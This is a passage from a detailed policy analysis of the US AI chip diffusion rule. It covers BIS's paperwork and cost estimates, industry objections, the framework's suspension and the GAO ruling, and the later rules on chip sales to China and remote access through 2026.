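The estimate could be defended if BIS meant a net increase, which would subtract licences that companies no longer needed. Exporters had needed licences to send chips to much of the Middle East and Central Asia since 2023, and one universal approval could replace dozens of them. A few large cloud companies buy a large share of advanced chips, so approving those companies would have removed many filings. The estimate could be about right if most big buyers obtained approval quickly and small buyers ordered directly from the manufacturer. BIS did not publish how many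 filings it expected the rule to add or remove, so readers could not check this.

### Work outside the four forms

Since 1995, the Paperwork Reduction Act has also covered notices and disclosures that an agency requires one private party to give another. The diffusion rule required several. An exporter using the exception for allies had to obtain a certification from each buyer once, then tell the buyer in writing with every shipment that the exception applied. BIS would have received the certification only from buyers whose purchases reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. Each notice could be a line in an email, but a large supplier might send thousands.

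Approved operators would have had more work. An applicant for national status had to list current and potential customers, explain how it would keep Chinese equipment out of its data centres, and show that it could verify that chips had stayed in the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Every operator had to disclose joint ventures with companies from embargoed countries and most investments by those companies.

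Approved operators had to file regular reports, and the regulation seems to have required much of the same information twice. One provision required operators to report their chip inventory by 15 January and 15 July. Another required an accounting of chips at each facility by 1 February and 1 August. An operator that followed both would have filed four reports a year. An operator with universal status also had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a new data centre and 60 days before moving chips between countries. If 30 operators each filed four reports, those reports would account for 120 of the 800 estimated submissions, before counting any licence applications.

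The most time-consuming part of the rule was probably data-centre security, which none of the four collections specifically covers. Operators had to meet the standards of FedRAMP High, a certification for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data. It has about 400 security controls, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to compliance every year. If documenting each control took an hour, one operator would need about 400 hours, roughly the total for all 800 licence applications by BIS's figures.

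The largest American cloud companies already had FedRAMP High certification for some services, so they would have needed less time. The Act also excludes work that a company would do anyway, and most chip exporters already screened their customers. But an operator in India or Brazil that had never worked for the US government would have started from nothing.

Much of the security work was not paperwork, and BIS was right to leave the cost of such work out of its paperwork estimate. Operators could not have windows in core server areas. They needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or a system that detected intruders and brought a response within 15 minutes. They also had to vet everyone who could enter a data centre unescorted, and end any dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from embargoed countries. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock for a year takes 8,760 hours,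 more than BIS's whole estimate for the reporting proposal.

Operators could avoid these costs by not applying for approval. But then their suppliers needed licences, and all the ordinary licences for a country shared a cap of about 50,000 H100s over three years. A company planning a large data centre outside the allied group would therefore have found approval hard to do without, even though applying was voluntary.

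Cloud companies and model developers also had checks to make. BIS advised American cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign if the US subsidiary of a company from outside the allied group wanted to train a model above the threshold, and to ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad. A developer that thought its closed model was exempt had to compare it with the best published model on widely used tests, or ask BIS for a ruling. These tasks might not lead to a submission, so the estimate of 800 filings may not include them.

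### The foundry rule of the following day

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a more detailed estimate for a related rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it published the next day, 16 January. The rule dealt with foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. BIS worried that Chinese buyers were placing orders through intermediaries that understated how powerful the chips would be. It told foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip unless a reliable company vouched for it.

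BIS named 33 approved chip designers and 24 approved companies that package and test chips. A foundry could still produce for other designers from Taiwan and many allied countries, but it had to report on them every quarter and complete a vetting form. The form asked, for example, whether a freight company was listed as the final destination or anyone seemed to be overpaying. BIS explained that collecting the reports from foundries kept the burden small because few foundries could make such chips.

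| | Diffusion rule | Foundry rule |
|---|---|---|
| Class under Executive Order 12866 | Significant | Not significant |
| Extra licence applications | Not given separately | 375 a year |
| Extra submissions tied to licence exceptions | Not given separately | 1,704 |
| All extra submissions | 800 | 2,079 |
| Time per licence application | 29.6 minutes | 29.4 minutes |
| Time per exception submission | 1.5 hours | 5 minutes |
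| Total hours given | None | 385, for the exception submissions |

The foundry rule is narrower than the diffusion rule but has more than two and a half times as many submissions. One reason may be that BIS included submissions "to BIS or to other parties involved in the transaction" in the foundry rule's count, as the Paperwork Reduction Act allows. If BIS had counted the diffusion rule's notices to allied buyers in the same way, those notices alone might have exceeded 800.

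The times for an exception submission are harder to explain, because both rules cite the same collection, number 0694-0137. BIS estimated 1.5 hours per submission in the diffusion rule and 5 minutes in the foundry rule, published a day later. If the two estimates were swapped, the diffusion rule's 800 submissions would take 67 hours and the foundry rule's 1,704 would take 2,556. BIS's total of 385 hours for the foundry rule matches neither estimate, since it works out at about 13.6 minutes per submission. BIS may have copied one of the averages from an older notice, or calculated the total separately for the new quarterly reports.

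The foundry estimate is easier to check than the diffusion rule's. BIS separated licence applications from other submissions and gave a number of hours, so a reader can find the inconsistency. BIS was preparing the diffusion rule at the same time and could have done the same there.

### How BIS weighed costs and benefits in words

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) discussed the diffusion rule's economic effects in the preamble, over about ten pages of background and explanation. It first warned that exporting advanced models, or the chips to make them, raised the chance that they would reach hostile governments or terrorists, who could use them for weapons or cyberattacks. BIS also wrote that the world could not get the full benefits of AI unless trustworthy foreign companies could buy large numbers of chips, and it accepted that American developers might need to build large clusters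 abroad to keep their lead.

These considerations shaped the rule. BIS created an exception for chips going to factories, laboratories and warehouses to limit disruption to supply chains. It delayed the compliance date so companies could study the text and comment. It did not control models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations because similar ones were already available abroad, and it exempted less capable closed models "to reduce the economic impact" on their developers.

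BIS compared benefits and risks most explicitly for published model weights. It judged that "for now" the benefits of letting developers publish weights freely outweighed the risks. It mentioned small research groups that test models for safety and small companies that had used open models to build leading translation software. It also thought the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, which lowered the risk. This reasoning considers an alternative, identifies who would gain or lose from it, and gives a reason for the choice, which is close to what a qualitative cost-benefit analysis should contain.

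BIS did much less of this analysis for the chip controls. It called a worldwide licence requirement "the most effective way" to deal with diversion, but did not compare it with, for example, a requirement limited to countries with a record of smuggling. It did not discuss whether buyers who reached a cap would turn to non-American chip suppliers. It predicted that trade in models and chips would continue "largely unimpeded", and the only reason it gave was the rule's focus on the most advanced AI.

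In the preamble, BIS did not estimate how many firms the rule would affect, whether companies exporting these chips, foreign buyers needing licences or operators seeking approval. Nor did it estimate the value of the trade, the cost of the security standards or how long licence decisions would take. The reporting proposal did give a range for the number of affected companies, from zero to 15.

BIS had done quantitative work on security. It based the limits for national operators on what it called an "extensive analysis" of the clusters needed to train the largest models and how fast they would grow. It set the limits so that each operator would stay about 12 months behind the leading developers. To judge what the limits would cost, BIS would also have had to forecast how many chips operators wanted to buy, but it published no such forecast.

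BIS also cited ECRA selectively. It cited the parts of the statute's policy section that call for narrowly tailored controls and for continuous evaluation of their effect on American leadership. It also quoted the first paragraph's wording on exports that would add to another country's military potential, but left out the paragraph's opening condition, which allows controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". The preamble shows that officials thought about economic effects, and the omission does not prove that they skipped this step. But a reader cannot tell from the preamble whether they expected the rule to cost American companies $10 million a year or $10 billion.

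### Significant, but probably not in the costliest class

BIS classed the diffusion rule as significant but did not specify whether it was economically significant, a designation that would have required a full published analysis. The rule would have been significant whatever its cost, because a worldwide cap on chip sales and the first export control on model weights clearly raised new policy issues.

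Other evidence suggests that the government did not put the rule in the costliest class. The Federal Register's online record (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) labels it "Other Significant", a category agencies use for significant rules below the economic threshold. But the label comes from the spring 2025 edition of the government's regulatory agenda, and by then the entry under the rule's identification number, 0694-AJ90, described a plan to rescind it. Officials might have classed the rescission differently from the original rule, especially as most companies had not yet had to comply.

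The effective date also suggests that BIS did not regard the diffusion rule as major. Under the Congressional Review Act, a major rule normally has to wait 60 days before taking effect, but this one took effect on 13 January, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. An agency can skip the wait for good cause, but it must give its reasons in the rule, and BIS gave none. The four-month delay in compliance still gave companies more time than the 60-day wait would have.

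If OIRA did put the rule in the lower class, its decision is hard to square with the size of the market. In January 2025 the threshold for the higher class was $200 million a year. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would buy about 6,700 H100s, or 13 percent of the three-year cap for a single country. Chips were scarce, so a manufacturer that could not sell to one country might have sold to another, and its net loss could have been far smaller. The foreign buyer would still have gone without the chips, and BIS had reason to count that loss too under the 2023 version of Circular A-4, then in force. Any estimate would have had to start with the number of chips the caps would hold back, and BIS did not publish one.

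## The dispute over the export framework's costs beyond paperwork

Opponents of the diffusion rule also did not publish an estimate of how many chips it would hold back. Between January and May 2025, chip makers, cloud companies and their trade associations warned of lost markets and offended allies. The Biden administration said most orders would not need a licence. Both sides gave few figures and did not explain how they had calculated most of them.

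Industry groups and the White House gave different accounts of whether the government had sought industry's input. On 13 January, the day BIS released the rule, the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC) and five other associations complained in a letter to Biden, *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), that BIS had neither gathered data from the public nor consulted companies. A White House fact sheet of the same day, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), mentions ten months of talks with companies, members of Congress and allies. Both accounts can be true, because officials can meet companies without publishing a proposal or asking for sales forecasts.

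### Claims about lost sales

The boldest claim came from Oracle, which rents out computing power and buys many AI chips. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, written about a leaked draft eight days before the rule came out, executive vice president Ken Glueck (2025) asserted that the rule would "shrink the global chip market for U.S. firms by 80 percent". He cites a newspaper article and shows no calculation.

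The 80 percent is almost certainly wrong as a share of sales. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, tracks AI data centres one by one. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, its analysis of the rule, found that most existing and planned capacity was in the United States and the 18 allies, which the caps did not cover. Even a total ban on sales to every capped country could not have removed four-fifths of the market. The percentage is closer to a share of countries. By Oracle's later count the caps applied to 143 countries, or 78 percent of the foreign countries in the rule's three groups, though most of them buy few chips. (MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, put the number of capped countries at about 120.)

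Patel and colleagues offer a better starting point. They calculated that one cloud company could use up a country's cap for 2025 to 2027 by building a single cluster of 20,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, at a cost of around $1 billion. They also estimated that developers were building about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia alone. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, that could power about 2.1 million H100s, more than 40 times the cap. Malaysia's cap would probably not have blocked all of those chips, because approved operators could build outside it and some of the planned sites might never have opened.

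The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of American chip revenue, called the framework "economically significant" in its comments to BIS but gave no dollar estimate. Its members knew what their customers had ordered, and the association could have combined those order figures without revealing any one company's. The omission is more noticeable because the association complained that BIS had written the rule without accurate data.

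The association was more convincing on the details of the caps. India and Luxembourg had the same cap. A one-for-one replacement for a failed chip could count against a country's allowance. The foundry rule made the counting worse, because many unfinished chips now counted as controlled ones. In the association's example, chips with a TPP of 0.9 million pass through several countries during manufacture, and 2.7 million is counted against the caps. A country with large packaging plants could reach its cap without keeping any finished chips.

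NVIDIA claimed that the rule was "already undercutting U.S. interests" four months before most companies had to comply. It gave no evidence, but Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* describes how that could happen. Customers in capped countries worried that they would not be able to buy enough computing power later, and such customers may sign with another supplier before any cap takes effect.

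Microsoft's own example is less persuasive. It had just announced a $700 million expansion of its data centres in Poland, a capped country. The framework would probably have allowed this expansion, though it might have limited later ones. At $30,000 each, $700 million would buy about 23,000 H100s, less than half of Poland's cap. As an approved operator, Microsoft could also have kept up to 7 percent of its computing power in Poland without any of it counting against the cap. It planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and 7 percent of that is $5.6 billion, eight times the cost of the Polish project.

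Oracle also attacked the rule that approved operators could place no more than 25 percent of their computing power in capped countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. Glueck (2025), in *America Last?*, divided 25 by 7 and concluded that the allowance would cover only about three and a half countries, leaving most of the others with nothing from approved operators. This doesn't follow, because an operator could put 1 percent in each of 25 countries. A small percentage can also be a lot of chips. An operator with 2 million H100s could put 140,000 in one country, nearly three times that country's cap. Patel and colleagues expected the major American cloud companies to stay comfortably within the 25 percent limit for several years.

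Glueck had a stronger point about security costs. Operators had to meet FedRAMP High, a government security standard that includes a control requiring data centres to be in places under US jurisdiction. He argued that no foreign data centre could therefore comply. BIS would presumably have waived that control, because enforcing it literally would have made an approval meant for building abroad unusable. The other controls would still have required expensive changes, for which Glueck gave no figure.

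Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported in 2024 that when earlier export controls hit Chinese companies, their American suppliers' shares fell relative to the market, a loss of about $130 billion in value. The suppliers' profits and employment also fell. At a 5 percent return, the lost value corresponds to $6.5 billion of profit a year. The diffusion rule could have cost far less, because it left most of the market open, while the earlier controls cut off named Chinese customers.

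### Whether buyers would turn to China

Microsoft called the rule a potential "gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector", because countries unable to rely on American chips would look for others. Seven Republican senators made a similar argument to the Commerce Secretary in April, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Semiconductor Industry Association cited Huawei's new data centre in Egypt and Alibaba's growing overseas cloud business. If these critics were right, an American supplier would lose both the first purchase and the repeat orders and software sales that follow it.

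In early 2025, China had few AI chips to sell. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) found in *Silent Saboteurs*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, that none of the data centres Huawei was building in the Middle East and North Africa had the hardware to run AI applications. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term because its chips were at least one to two generations behind. The caps covered only 2025 to 2027, and Chinese suppliers would have struggled to take many customers in that time.

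The longer term was less certain. Goujon and colleagues cited press reports that Huawei's manufacturer had raised the usable share of the AI chips it produced from 20 to 40 percent in a year, enough to double the usable output from each silicon wafer. They also pointed out that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released a strong AI model that anyone could download, so a country could adopt Chinese models while still running them on American chips.

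Later evidence suggests that demand for American chips remained high even in China. In January 2026, BIS began allowing some exports there of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, cites reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than 2 million by that month, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. These buyers had the easiest access to Huawei's chips, so their orders weaken the critics' forecast for the first years of the framework, though they can't show what Brazil or India would have bought in 2030.

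### Allies under the caps

Morrison Foerster noted that European Union officials feared the rule would limit access to chips they needed. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the list of 18 allies, although the EU has a single market in which goods are supposed to move freely. A German company could buy chips for a data centre in Munich under the exception for allies, but it needed a licence, another exception or approved status to install them in Warsaw. The European Commission argued on the day of the rule's release that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk.

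The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the caps applied to more than twenty NATO allies. The correct number is 19, because the alliance has 32 members, including the United States, and 12 of the others were exempt. Those 19 countries are still most of NATO and include Poland and the Czech Republic.

It is hard to put a dollar value on lost goodwill. A country that resents the caps might refuse to help with other American export controls, such as those on chip-making machines, and that refusal could matter more than the lost chip sales. BIS said in general terms that it chose the 18 countries because their governments guarded against the diversion of technology and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. But it did not discuss the possible harm from leaving out Poland.

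### The case for the framework

The framework's supporters wanted the government to use the world's dependence on American chip technology while it lasted. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, described this reasoning the day after the rule's release in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025). He treats computing power as leverage that the United States could use to keep its lead and manage security risks while still letting other countries benefit from AI. A government that wanted more chips would have to accept American security standards. Goujon and colleagues inferred a similar aim, to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could offer an alternative.

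Smuggling was the more immediate concern. According to Patel and colleagues, dealers were buying restricted Nvidia chips in countries that needed no licence and re-exporting them to China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At $30,000 per chip, the median would be worth $4.2 billion.

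The framework would have stopped some of this trade, though perhaps less than its supporters hoped. A buyer could still have obtained about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, so 83 front companies could together have bought about 140,000. Patel and colleagues pointed out this loophole and compared it to Huawei's use of shell companies to buy other technology. The buyers' certifications would at least have given investigators names to follow up.

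The White House's main argument on costs was that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders fell below the limit for small orders and so needed no licence. It gave no data, but the claim is plausible because universities and hospitals rarely buy 1,700 advanced chips at once. However, a count of orders is a poor measure of sales. If a supplier receives 990 orders for 50 chips each and ten orders for 20,000 each, 99 percent of the orders are small, but the ten large ones account for 80 percent of the chips.

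The small-order limit also did not cover sales through distributors. The Semiconductor Industry Association saw no need for this exclusion, since a manufacturer usually knows who will use the equipment before it ships. The limit would quickly have allowed fewer chips as they got faster, because some of the association's members had raised their products' performance nearly fourfold in two years.

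Supporters could also point out that many customers in the Middle East and Central Asia could have placed small orders under the framework without the licence they had previously needed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out a presumption of approval for larger orders until a country reached its cap.

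Companies also disagreed among themselves. Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards and use restrictions, remove the caps, and give Commerce more resources to run the system. Its size made demanding standards easier to meet than they were for most competitors, so the parts it supported may also have helped its business. Patel and colleagues went further, calling the framework "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Microsoft's public opposition to the caps makes that charge less plausible for the rule as a whole.

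Much of the disagreement was about how soon AI would matter. Patel and colleagues thought the controls were justified if access to computing power over the next few years would decide which country led the world. If AI took longer to affect the economy, the controls would have damaged American companies for little gain.

### The cost of waiting for a licence

Waiting time and lost orders do not count as paperwork burden. An exporter that spends 29.6 minutes on an application and then waits two months has a paperwork burden of 29.6 minutes, whether BIS approves or refuses a $500 million sale.

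BIS handled about 38,000 licence applications in fiscal year 2023 and took an average of 38 days on each, according to Reuters. Another 800 would have increased the number of applications by about 2 percent. But chip applications would have needed more attention than most, because officials would have had to check who owned the buyer and how much of the country's cap remained.

At 7 percent a year, a 38-day delay on $1 billion of orders costs $7.3 million in interest, and a 90-day delay costs $17.3 million. By comparison, the half-hour of paperwork on one application costs about $123 at $250 an hour. Advanced chips also lose value quickly as faster ones appear, so a buyer that receives them three months late has less time to earn back the price.

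Operators seeking approved status faced a more complicated process. Patel and colleagues counted 19 sets of requirements and noted that four departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy) had to agree. They expected the largest American companies to complete the process fairly easily. For others, buying chips while waiting for a decision was risky, because the purchases could use up their small-order allowance or the country's cap before the government rejected their application.

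The caps could have lengthened the queue of applications by giving suppliers a reason to apply early, and for as many chips as possible, before a country's allowance ran out. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that companies might do this partly to shut out competitors. The required purchase orders would have discouraged purely speculative applications, but a large buyer could still have signed its contracts early. The association also predicted avoidable applications for repairs, because the exception for chip factories covered development, production and storage but not maintenance.

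The association doubted that BIS had enough staff to run the framework while the government was cutting jobs. Later events gave this some support. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of export licence applications had stalled amid turmoil at the bureau, and that one official called the backlog the longest in more than thirty years. The backlog built up without any extra applications from the framework, which BIS had said in May it would not enforce. The backlog had more to do with the bureau's management than with the rule, but it shows that a 38-day average would have been an unreliable forecast.

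### Would the framework have passed the $200 million threshold?

The framework was economically significant if its yearly effect was likely to reach $200 million. That effect depends on how many chip sales the caps and license refusals would have blocked and how many of those chips suppliers would have sold to other buyers, neither of which is known.

A reasonable range for blocked sales is $500 million to $10 billion a year. At $30,000 per H100, the lower figure equals about 17,000 chips, roughly a third of one country's three-year cap. The upper figure is about 9 percent of the $115 billion that Nvidia earned from data-centre products in its fiscal year to January 2025. An intermediate figure of $2 billion a year equals 200,000 H100s over three years, about a tenth of the number that the data centres planned for Malaysia could power.

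The table shows how many of the blocked chips the suppliers would have had to resell to keep the yearly loss below $200 million. The last column counts only lost profit, at an assumed margin of 70 percent, because a company avoids the production cost of chips it does not make.

| Blocked sales per year | Share resold to keep lost sales below $200 million | Share resold to keep lost profit below $200 million |
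|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 60% | 43% |
| $2 billion | 90% | 86% |
| $10 billion | 98% | 97% |

Resale on this scale was possible. Patel and colleagues thought the framework might not reduce total chip shipments much, because companies would build more in the United States and allied countries instead. The Institute for Progress has argued that by 2026 supply was so tight that each H200 made for China displaced newer chips with 1.7 times its processing performance. But conditions were less clear in January 2025, when Patel and colleagues wrote that H100 rental prices were falling sharply, a sign that some buyers already had enough chips. If suppliers had resold 95 percent of the blocked chips, $2 billion of blocked sales would have meant $100 million of lost sales, below the threshold, while $10 billion would have meant $500 million, well above it.

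The cost of licensing delays alone would probably not have reached $200 million a year. At 7 percent interest, that would have required about $27 billion of orders a year to wait 38 days for licences, or about $11.6 billion to wait 90 days.

OIRA's test counts transfers as well as lost sales and delay. If chips intended for a small Malaysian operator go to Microsoft instead, Nvidia may lose nothing, but the operator loses business to Microsoft. Patel and colleagues expected large shifts of this kind. On their figures, if one $1 billion cluster moved each year, its cost would be five times the threshold. An economist would count the income from the cluster as the transfer, which is smaller than its cost, but a handful of such moves would be enough to meet the threshold. Material harm to competition would also have put the framework in the costliest class, and the Semiconductor Industry Association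 predicted "a global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies.

Benefits also count toward the $200 million annual threshold for economic significance. The officials who defended the framework believed it would help keep AI out of weapons programmes and preserve American leadership in a technology they expected to transform the economy. They would have had little reason to impose caps on more than 100 countries if they thought those benefits were worth less than $200 million a year. Their argument therefore implies that the rule was economically significant, even if every blocked chip had found another buyer.

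The framework very probably belonged in the most costly class of rules. OIRA could have defended a lower classification by assuming that nearly all the chips would be resold and that the security benefits and transfers were too uncertain to count. But regulatory analysis is meant to deal with uncertainty, and BIS could have published a range of estimates.

A full analysis would have had to compare the framework with alternatives, such as the version without caps that Microsoft wanted. BIS could have asked chip makers and cloud companies in confidence for the demand forecasts this required during the ten months of talks. The length of the talks would also have made it hard to argue that an emergency left no time for the analysis.

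## The framework's suspension, repeal and replacement, 2025 to 2026

BIS ended enforcement of the diffusion rule without doing that analysis either. It announced the decision in a press release on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, imposed burdensome new requirements on companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Industry had been making the same complaints since January, and BIS did not quantify any of them. It promised to rescind the rule formally and to issue a replacement, which took another 18 months.

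A rule that repealed or suspended the framework would have needed a paperwork estimate and a classification under Executive Order 12866. The press release had neither. Six months later, BIS used a notice in the Federal Register (2025) to suspend for a year another export rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies owned by listed parties. BIS classed that suspension as not significant and estimated 245 fewer applications during the year under the OMB control number for licence applications. A similar notice for the framework would have had to state how many of the 800 expected filings would no longer be made, and BIS might have had to explain where the 800 came from.

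### The deregulation order and its security exemption

Executive Order 14192, Trump's deregulation order of January 2025, requires agencies to identify ten rules to repeal for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs with the savings, so they have to estimate both in dollars. Section 5(a) exempts regulations that concern national security, so BIS can add a chip control without finding ten rules to repeal, and it has little reason to calculate the savings when it removes a control.

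The exemption has some odd results. BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China was exempt, although it opened the way to billions of dollars of sales. In the same issue of the Federal Register (2026), the Commerce Department deleted parts of a 1980s programme that used official mail to help find missing children, including a section that named a contact person who had died. Commerce counted this change as a deregulatory action under the order.

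### The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse any application to sell advanced AI chips to China. From 15 January it considered applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200. BIS issued the change as a final rule and did not invite comments before or after.

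An applicant had to do a good deal more than fill in the standard form. It had to certify that:

- American customers would not wait longer for their chips because of the sale;
- the sale would not divert factory capacity from chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau would stay at or below half of its shipments to American users;
- the buyer would screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

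It also had to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Before each shipment was exported, an independent American laboratory had to test samples from it in the United States.

BIS estimated 100 more licence applications a year, explaining only that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. It had given no explanation for the 800 filings of 2025. BIS allowed 29.7 minutes for each application, which makes 49.5 hours for 100, but it gave the total as 28.3 hours. It expected only a "minimal increase" in paperwork for the laboratory results.

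Both totals are far too low if the time per application has to cover the certifications. To show that no American order will be delayed, an applicant needs production schedules, order books and probably some discussion with the factory in Taiwan. At 40 hours an application, 100 applications would take 4,000 hours, close to BIS's estimate for the whole AI reporting proposal.

In the January 2026 rule, BIS estimated that a licence exception filing would take 5 minutes, as it had in the foundry rule. The diffusion rule's estimate of 1.5 hours therefore looks like the mistake. By BIS's averages, the diffusion rule's paperwork burden was probably even smaller than the notice implied.

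BIS classed the January rule as significant but didn't specify whether it was economically significant. The threshold for that had returned to $100 million a year by then. At $30,000 a chip, a sale of about 3,300 H200s reaches it, and Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than 2 million. The rule's certifications were supposed to prevent sales to China from displacing sales to American customers. If they worked, much of the revenue would be new, and the rule should have been classed as economically significant. This undercuts an argument BIS could have made, that chips sold to China would mostly displace sales to other buyers and so have a small net effect.

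The largest charge on these sales came from a presidential proclamation, issued at about the same time as the rule, that imposed a 25 percent tariff on advanced chips. The law firm Gibson Dunn analysed the two together. The tariff applied to chips made in Taiwan because the testing requirement meant they had to enter the United States on their way to China. BIS estimated that all the extra applications would take 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, which comes to $7,075 at $250 an hour. The tariff on a single $30,000 chip is higher, at $7,500.

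### The withdrawn replacement

BIS sent a replacement for the diffusion rule to OIRA on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. The submission suggests that officials considered the replacement significant. Because BIS withdrew the rule before publication, it did not have to disclose anything it had written about costs.

The diffusion rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and BIS had now gone ten months without enforcing it.

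### The Government Accountability Office's decision

Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in November 2025 whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. If it did, BIS should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. GAO answered on 12 May 2026. The law firm Pillsbury describes the reasoning, which ran as follows:

1. GAO separated the two things BIS had announced, a plan to rescind the framework and an instruction not to enforce it.
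2. On the plan, it agreed with Commerce that there was nothing to review yet. Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind the framework, which remained in the regulations.
3. On the instruction, it applied the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule, which the Congressional Review Act borrows. A rule is an "agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect". Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the framework from then on against anybody, which fitted the definition.
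4. It then considered the Act's three exceptions. The one that mattered most covers an agency's internal organisation, procedure or practice, provided the rule does not substantially affect outsiders. GAO found that the instruction suspended duties that companies would otherwise have had, including licensing and reporting.
5. It concluded that the instruction was a rule. BIS had not sent it to Congress or to GAO.

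Commerce had helped to defeat its own case in the fourth step by describing the action as having a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". GAO took this as confirmation that the action affected outsiders.

Under GAO's reasoning, agencies can still drop individual cases. BIS could decide not to pursue a company that had shipped chips to Poland without a licence, but the announcement was a problem because it covered every company and every future shipment.

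The decision had limited force. GAO can't strike down an agency's action, and the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing compliance with the act. Under Senate practice, such a decision can allow a vote to disapprove the rule, but Trump could have vetoed a disapproval. Disapproval would also have revived a framework that few companies wanted.

Because BIS did not submit the instruction, OIRA did not have to decide whether the instruction was a major rule, and BIS did not have to send GAO any cost-benefit analysis it had. It would have been awkward for the administration to tell Congress that ending the framework was a minor matter, given what Commerce had claimed about the marketplace.

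The decision also left exporters with a compliance cost that no burden estimate includes. According to Pillsbury, the framework was still legally in effect, and the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). A company that shipped chips in June 2025 without a licence the framework required could in theory face a penalty until June 2030, although it would have a good argument that it had relied on the press release. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the framework, so careful companies were paying for compliance work on a rule that BIS had said it would not enforce.

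It was also unclear which rules the press release had suspended. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company received them outside China. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, traces that requirement to 2023. The pause in enforcement did not cover it, but BIS did not say so for a year.

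### Anthropic's models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, without publishing any rule, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of AI licensing.

Almost none of the analytical duties apply to an order like this, directed at one company. Executive Order 12866 covers only statements of general applicability, so OIRA does not review such orders. The Paperwork Reduction Act applies only to requests for information from ten or more respondents. The Congressional Review Act exempts rules of particular applicability, which would not include an instruction to every chip exporter but probably would include a demand to a single developer. ECRA's policy of giving full consideration to the economy still applied, but no one outside the government could check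 whether officials had followed it.

The cost may have been large. The models were unavailable for 19 days, so Anthropic would have lost $100 million in sales if it lost about $5.3 million a day. Some customers presumably switched to its older models and kept paying, and others may have moved to competitors permanently. The government would have found it hard to estimate these effects in advance, especially if it thought the danger was urgent, but it could have estimated them afterwards.

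The only published licence requirement written specifically for model weights was in the diffusion rule, which BIS was not enforcing. If officials wanted a general control on the most advanced models, they could have used that text, which OIRA had already reviewed, but they would have had to enforce at least part of the framework they had denounced. An order to one company was faster and much easier to reverse, but it didn't tell other developers what would lead to a similar order against them.

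### The November 2026 chip rule

BIS repealed most of the framework on 19 November 2026, in an interim final rule that also created new controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the repeal as a formality, since BIS had never enforced the framework. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement and the classification for model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the exception for chips going to factories and similar sites, as well as the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. BIS also restored the pre-2025 licence requirements for the Middle East, Central Asia and other regions.

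The main new control covers rented computing power. A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips can rent time on them in another country, such as at a data centre in Malaysia. BIS had long allowed this. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) cites a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, a view it repeated in 2014. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS explicit power over remote access, but it had not become law when Gibson Dunn wrote about it.

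BIS got round the difficulty by attaching the licence to the chips. The test works like this:

1. An exporter, or anyone else transferring the chips, must ask whether they will go into a data centre that serves companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
2. If so, it must find out whether those companies will have access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The figure covers a single data centre or several linked ones that share work.
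3. If the exporter knows that the total will exceed this, it needs a licence, which BIS considers case by case.
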